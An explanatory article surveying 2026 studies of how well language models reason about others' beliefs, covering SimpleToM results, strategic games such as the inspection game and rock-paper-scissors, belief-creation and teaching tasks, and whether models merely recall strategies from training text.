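The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added later. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
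| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

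The first column probably overstates what the models understand. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%, as in Kosinski's first test. Usually answering "no" would explain how a model with only 1 billion parameters could score 91.8%. The last question is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy food is a bad choice given the facts, even if Mary is not to blame. But Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

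### What reduces the gap

Models did much better when reminded of their own answers about what the character knew. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the character's behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, compared with 62.8% when Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step. Its accuracy at judging whether behaviour was reasonable rose less, from 15.3% to 42.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 24.9% to 84.1%.

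In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues investigated whether models can't work out the consequences of a belief or can but don't unless prompted. They tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks. Besides reminders, they tried putting answered questions in the prompt, and briefly training a small set of added parameters on the same answered questions before resetting those parameters.

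Without help, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of questions about what they would do. Accuracy on questions about what they would do rose to 37.1% with the brief training, 63.2% with a reminder, 66.0% with an answered question, and 69.7% with a reminder and training combined. So most of the improvement required no change to the model's parameters. But the answered question also lowered accuracy on questions about reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% for the same model on those questions, which suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers obtain the answers.

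The gap was also much smaller on other tests. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but never exceeded 9 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters. On DynToM, where mental states change over time, Qwen 2.5 7B did better on questions about how those states changed than on questions about what they were.

On DynToM, the three models also struggled to reason about beliefs even when the prompt included a table of every character's mental states. They scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%, where guessing would give about 13%. This failure differs from the one on SimpleToM, where the models often seem not to use a belief until someone mentions it. Saxena and colleagues conclude that some failures are recoverable, but leave open whether the models also lack part of the ability.

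### From belief to move

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied models' own choices in games rather than their predictions of what others will do. Three open models repeatedly chose between A and B against an opponent who played A with a fixed probability. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate that probability from a model's internal activity just before it chose. These estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. In about 95% of games, choosing the best reply to the classifier's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play.

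The models seem to predict the opponent's move without using the prediction, but some of the lost earnings may reflect poor choices in general. In the example game that Sobotka and colleagues print, B pays more than A whatever the opponent does, so choosing well requires no prediction. If the payoffs are random, about half of such games have an option that is better whatever the opponent does. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

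Making models act without writing anything first can greatly affect their performance. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) used a test like the false-belief task, in which the model answers by choosing an action. Under this restriction, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while people did well. Some newer models still matched people at modelling others.

### The inspection game

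*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games to estimate how deeply players reason about an opponent, comparing 2,099 model agents with 251 people. The agents were separate runs of four models (DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), so their large number makes the averages more precise but does not widen the range of systems tested.

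In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gets 50 for working when the employer inspects or shirking when he doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The computer learns from the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what she expects. The game lasts 150 rounds.

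Sohail and colleagues compared formulas for how a player might choose. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the employer will not inspect. She works, and he does inspect. (The figures in this example are invented.)

- **Reinforcement learning:** working has just paid off, so she becomes more likely to work again. This formula ignores the employer's thinking.
- **Fictitious play:** she lowers her estimate that he won't inspect. With a learning rate of 0.3, it becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35, so she should work.
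- **Influence play:** she also considers that he saw her working and may now see less need to inspect. If she thinks he had given her working a probability of only 0.2, and she gives his surprise a weight of 0.25, her estimate becomes 0.35 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.55. She should now shirk.

A fourth formula assumes that the player works at a fixed rate regardless of what happens. As in the studies of blame, the researchers asked which formula best described the choices. They fitted each formula's learning rates and other parameters to the players' choices, then estimated how well it would predict choices it had not been fitted to. They also simulated the game using the best formula to see whether it produced behavior like that of the real players.

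Influence play best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5. This counts against simpler explanations in which GPT-5 repeats whatever was rewarded before, tracks only how often the employer inspects, or ignores the history. But the formula does not describe GPT-5 completely. GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds, whereas the simulated players changed theirs in 43%.

GPT-5 earned 26.6 per round and people about 27.2, which was not a significant difference. Tossing a coin would earn 25 on average, so neither gained much from reasoning about the employer. Predictable players did much worse. For example, DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt worked in only 1.4% of rounds and earned 18.0 per round.

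The researchers then had the other three models predict the employer's move first, and the agent's choice was the best reply to that prediction. All three earned more, and GPT-4.1 reached 27.8. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. These two models seem to have earned more by becoming less predictable, without understanding the employer any better.

### Rock, paper, scissors

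In the second game, players faced three computer opponents for 40 rounds each, and each opponent reasoned to a different depth. Suppose the player and the opponent have both mostly played rock. A level-0 opponent sticks to its habit and plays rock. A level-1 opponent expects the player to keep playing rock, so it plays paper. A level-2 opponent expects the player to counter its usual rock with paper, so it plays scissors. The best strategy is to reason one level deeper than the opponent.

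GPT-5 earned more than people against all three opponents. It was the only group that did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. The formula that fitted GPT-5 best simulates opponents at several depths of reasoning and gives more weight to the depths that have predicted well. It fitted better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play and two hybrids of them. A closely related formula indicated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, whichever opponent it faced. People clearly did this only against the simplest opponent.

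The comparison was not quite equal, because GPT-5 had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had no record and three seconds per move. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge the difference in records. They also found no significant correlation, for people or models, between how often a player chose the right depth and how much it earned. One would expect such a correlation if players won by reasoning at the right depth.

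None of the rival formulas learns what an opponent tends to do after particular combinations of moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that such learning may be enough to outperform people. The human and model players faced 15 computer opponents for 300 rounds each. Against the opponents that followed fixed patterns, GPT 5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models won more often than the 411 people did.

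The researchers had an AI system search for short programs that predicted each group's moves. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also used the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. None of the programs represented what the opponent thought about the player. A similar table might beat Sohail and colleagues' opponents, although a record of ten rounds would contain only about one example of each combination of two moves. The fits therefore rule out simple counting and repeating what worked, but not every way of winning without thinking about the opponent's beliefs.

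### Making someone believe something

In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues reversed the false-belief task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The player gets a list of beliefs and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. To give Sally a false belief about a ball, for example, the player can let her see it in the basket, send her out of the room and move it to the box. In harder versions, the goal concerns what one character believes about another's beliefs, or up to three goals must all hold at the end.

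The 600 tasks set each of 120 goals in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story that produced the same beliefs and passed only if it answered every question about them correctly. The table shows what percentage of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs each model passed, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
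|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Three of the models were much worse at creating beliefs than at describing them, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. It was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop version of the task and had first passed two simple tasks. All the models and the human participants were better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

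GPT-5's answers were a poor guide to which tasks it could perform. It succeeded at 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of the tasks whose questions it had answered incorrectly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training as an agent may make tasks that involve action easier for GPT-5. Another possible reason is that a player can choose the simplest way to produce a belief, while a reader has to follow whatever happens in the story.

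Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was less robust than people when the setting changed. On false beliefs, its success rate had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings, compared with 0.0005 for people. But with 88 tasks per setting and a success rate near 80%, chance alone could produce a variance of up to about 0.0019, so the evidence that GPT-5 is less robust is weak, at least for false beliefs.

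The researchers accept that shortcuts could explain some of the successes, because the characters always obey and the same steps for Sally's ball work in any building. Those steps are less useful for beliefs about beliefs, though, and the newer models created these about as easily as simple beliefs.

### Choosing what to teach

A good teacher also has to work out what someone else doesn't know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a task from an earlier study of people. A student moves down a network of connected points and collects a reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's path, and may reveal one connection.

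In an example from the instructions, the student collects 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4, although the last step could have led to a point worth 3. The teacher knows that students take the best path they are aware of, so this student must not know about the connection to that point. Revealing it would raise the total to 6.

The researchers compared several formulas for how teachers choose which connection to reveal. In one, the teacher infers what the student doesn't know and reveals the most useful connection. In a weaker version, the teacher doesn't consider that the student was trying to do well. In others, the teacher ignores the student and favours connections between valuable points or low down in the network. The full inference formula fitted most of the models best, although some people use the simpler rules. Most models also tended to do well on the same networks that people did well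 on.

Before choosing a connection to teach, some of Harootonian and colleagues' models then had to mark three that the student probably didn't know. In the earlier study, this exercise had improved people's teaching even after it stopped. The models marked sensible connections but did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some got worse. One reason may be that many already scored close to the maximum. In SimpleToM, by contrast, reminding models what a character knew greatly improved their predictions. Getting a model to state a relevant fact therefore does not always improve its next choice.

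### Have the models read the strategy somewhere?

A sceptic could say that these strategies are in the training text. Books explain how to outguess an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, and psychology papers describe how to give Sally a false belief. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support. It found that models' skill at classic games was fragile, and that showing them solved examples of games with two options per player reduced their success from 34% to 10%, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were matching templates instead of calculating.

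Disguising a familiar game is one way to test the objection. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns picking numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a square so that the winning sets are the lines of tic-tac-toe. Models played about as well in disguised games as in the originals, so their success did not depend on the familiar wording. But they often recognised the hidden game, and could then have used whatever they remembered about it. For the same reason, Sohail and colleagues' replacement of rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z probably did little to stop models from relying on memory.

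Games against opponents that respond to the player give better evidence that a model is doing more than reciting. A model may have read that it should think one step ahead, but it can't have read what a particular opponent will do in round 23. It has to combine the advice with what has happened so far, as a person would. GPT-5's results against the deeper opponents are therefore hard to explain as recitation, although they may still come from learning patterns in the opponent's moves.

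The teaching task is less familiar than rock-paper-scissors, and the right connection to reveal depends on the student's path, but Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could still have learned a rule that links paths to good advice without representing what the student knows. They suggest testing models with students who behave unusually. For example, if the teacher learns that a student picks paths at random, a missed reward is no longer evidence that the student didn't know how to reach it. A model that infers what students know should then stop assuming that the student doesn't know the missed connection, while a model that relies on a learned rule would probably give the same advice as before.
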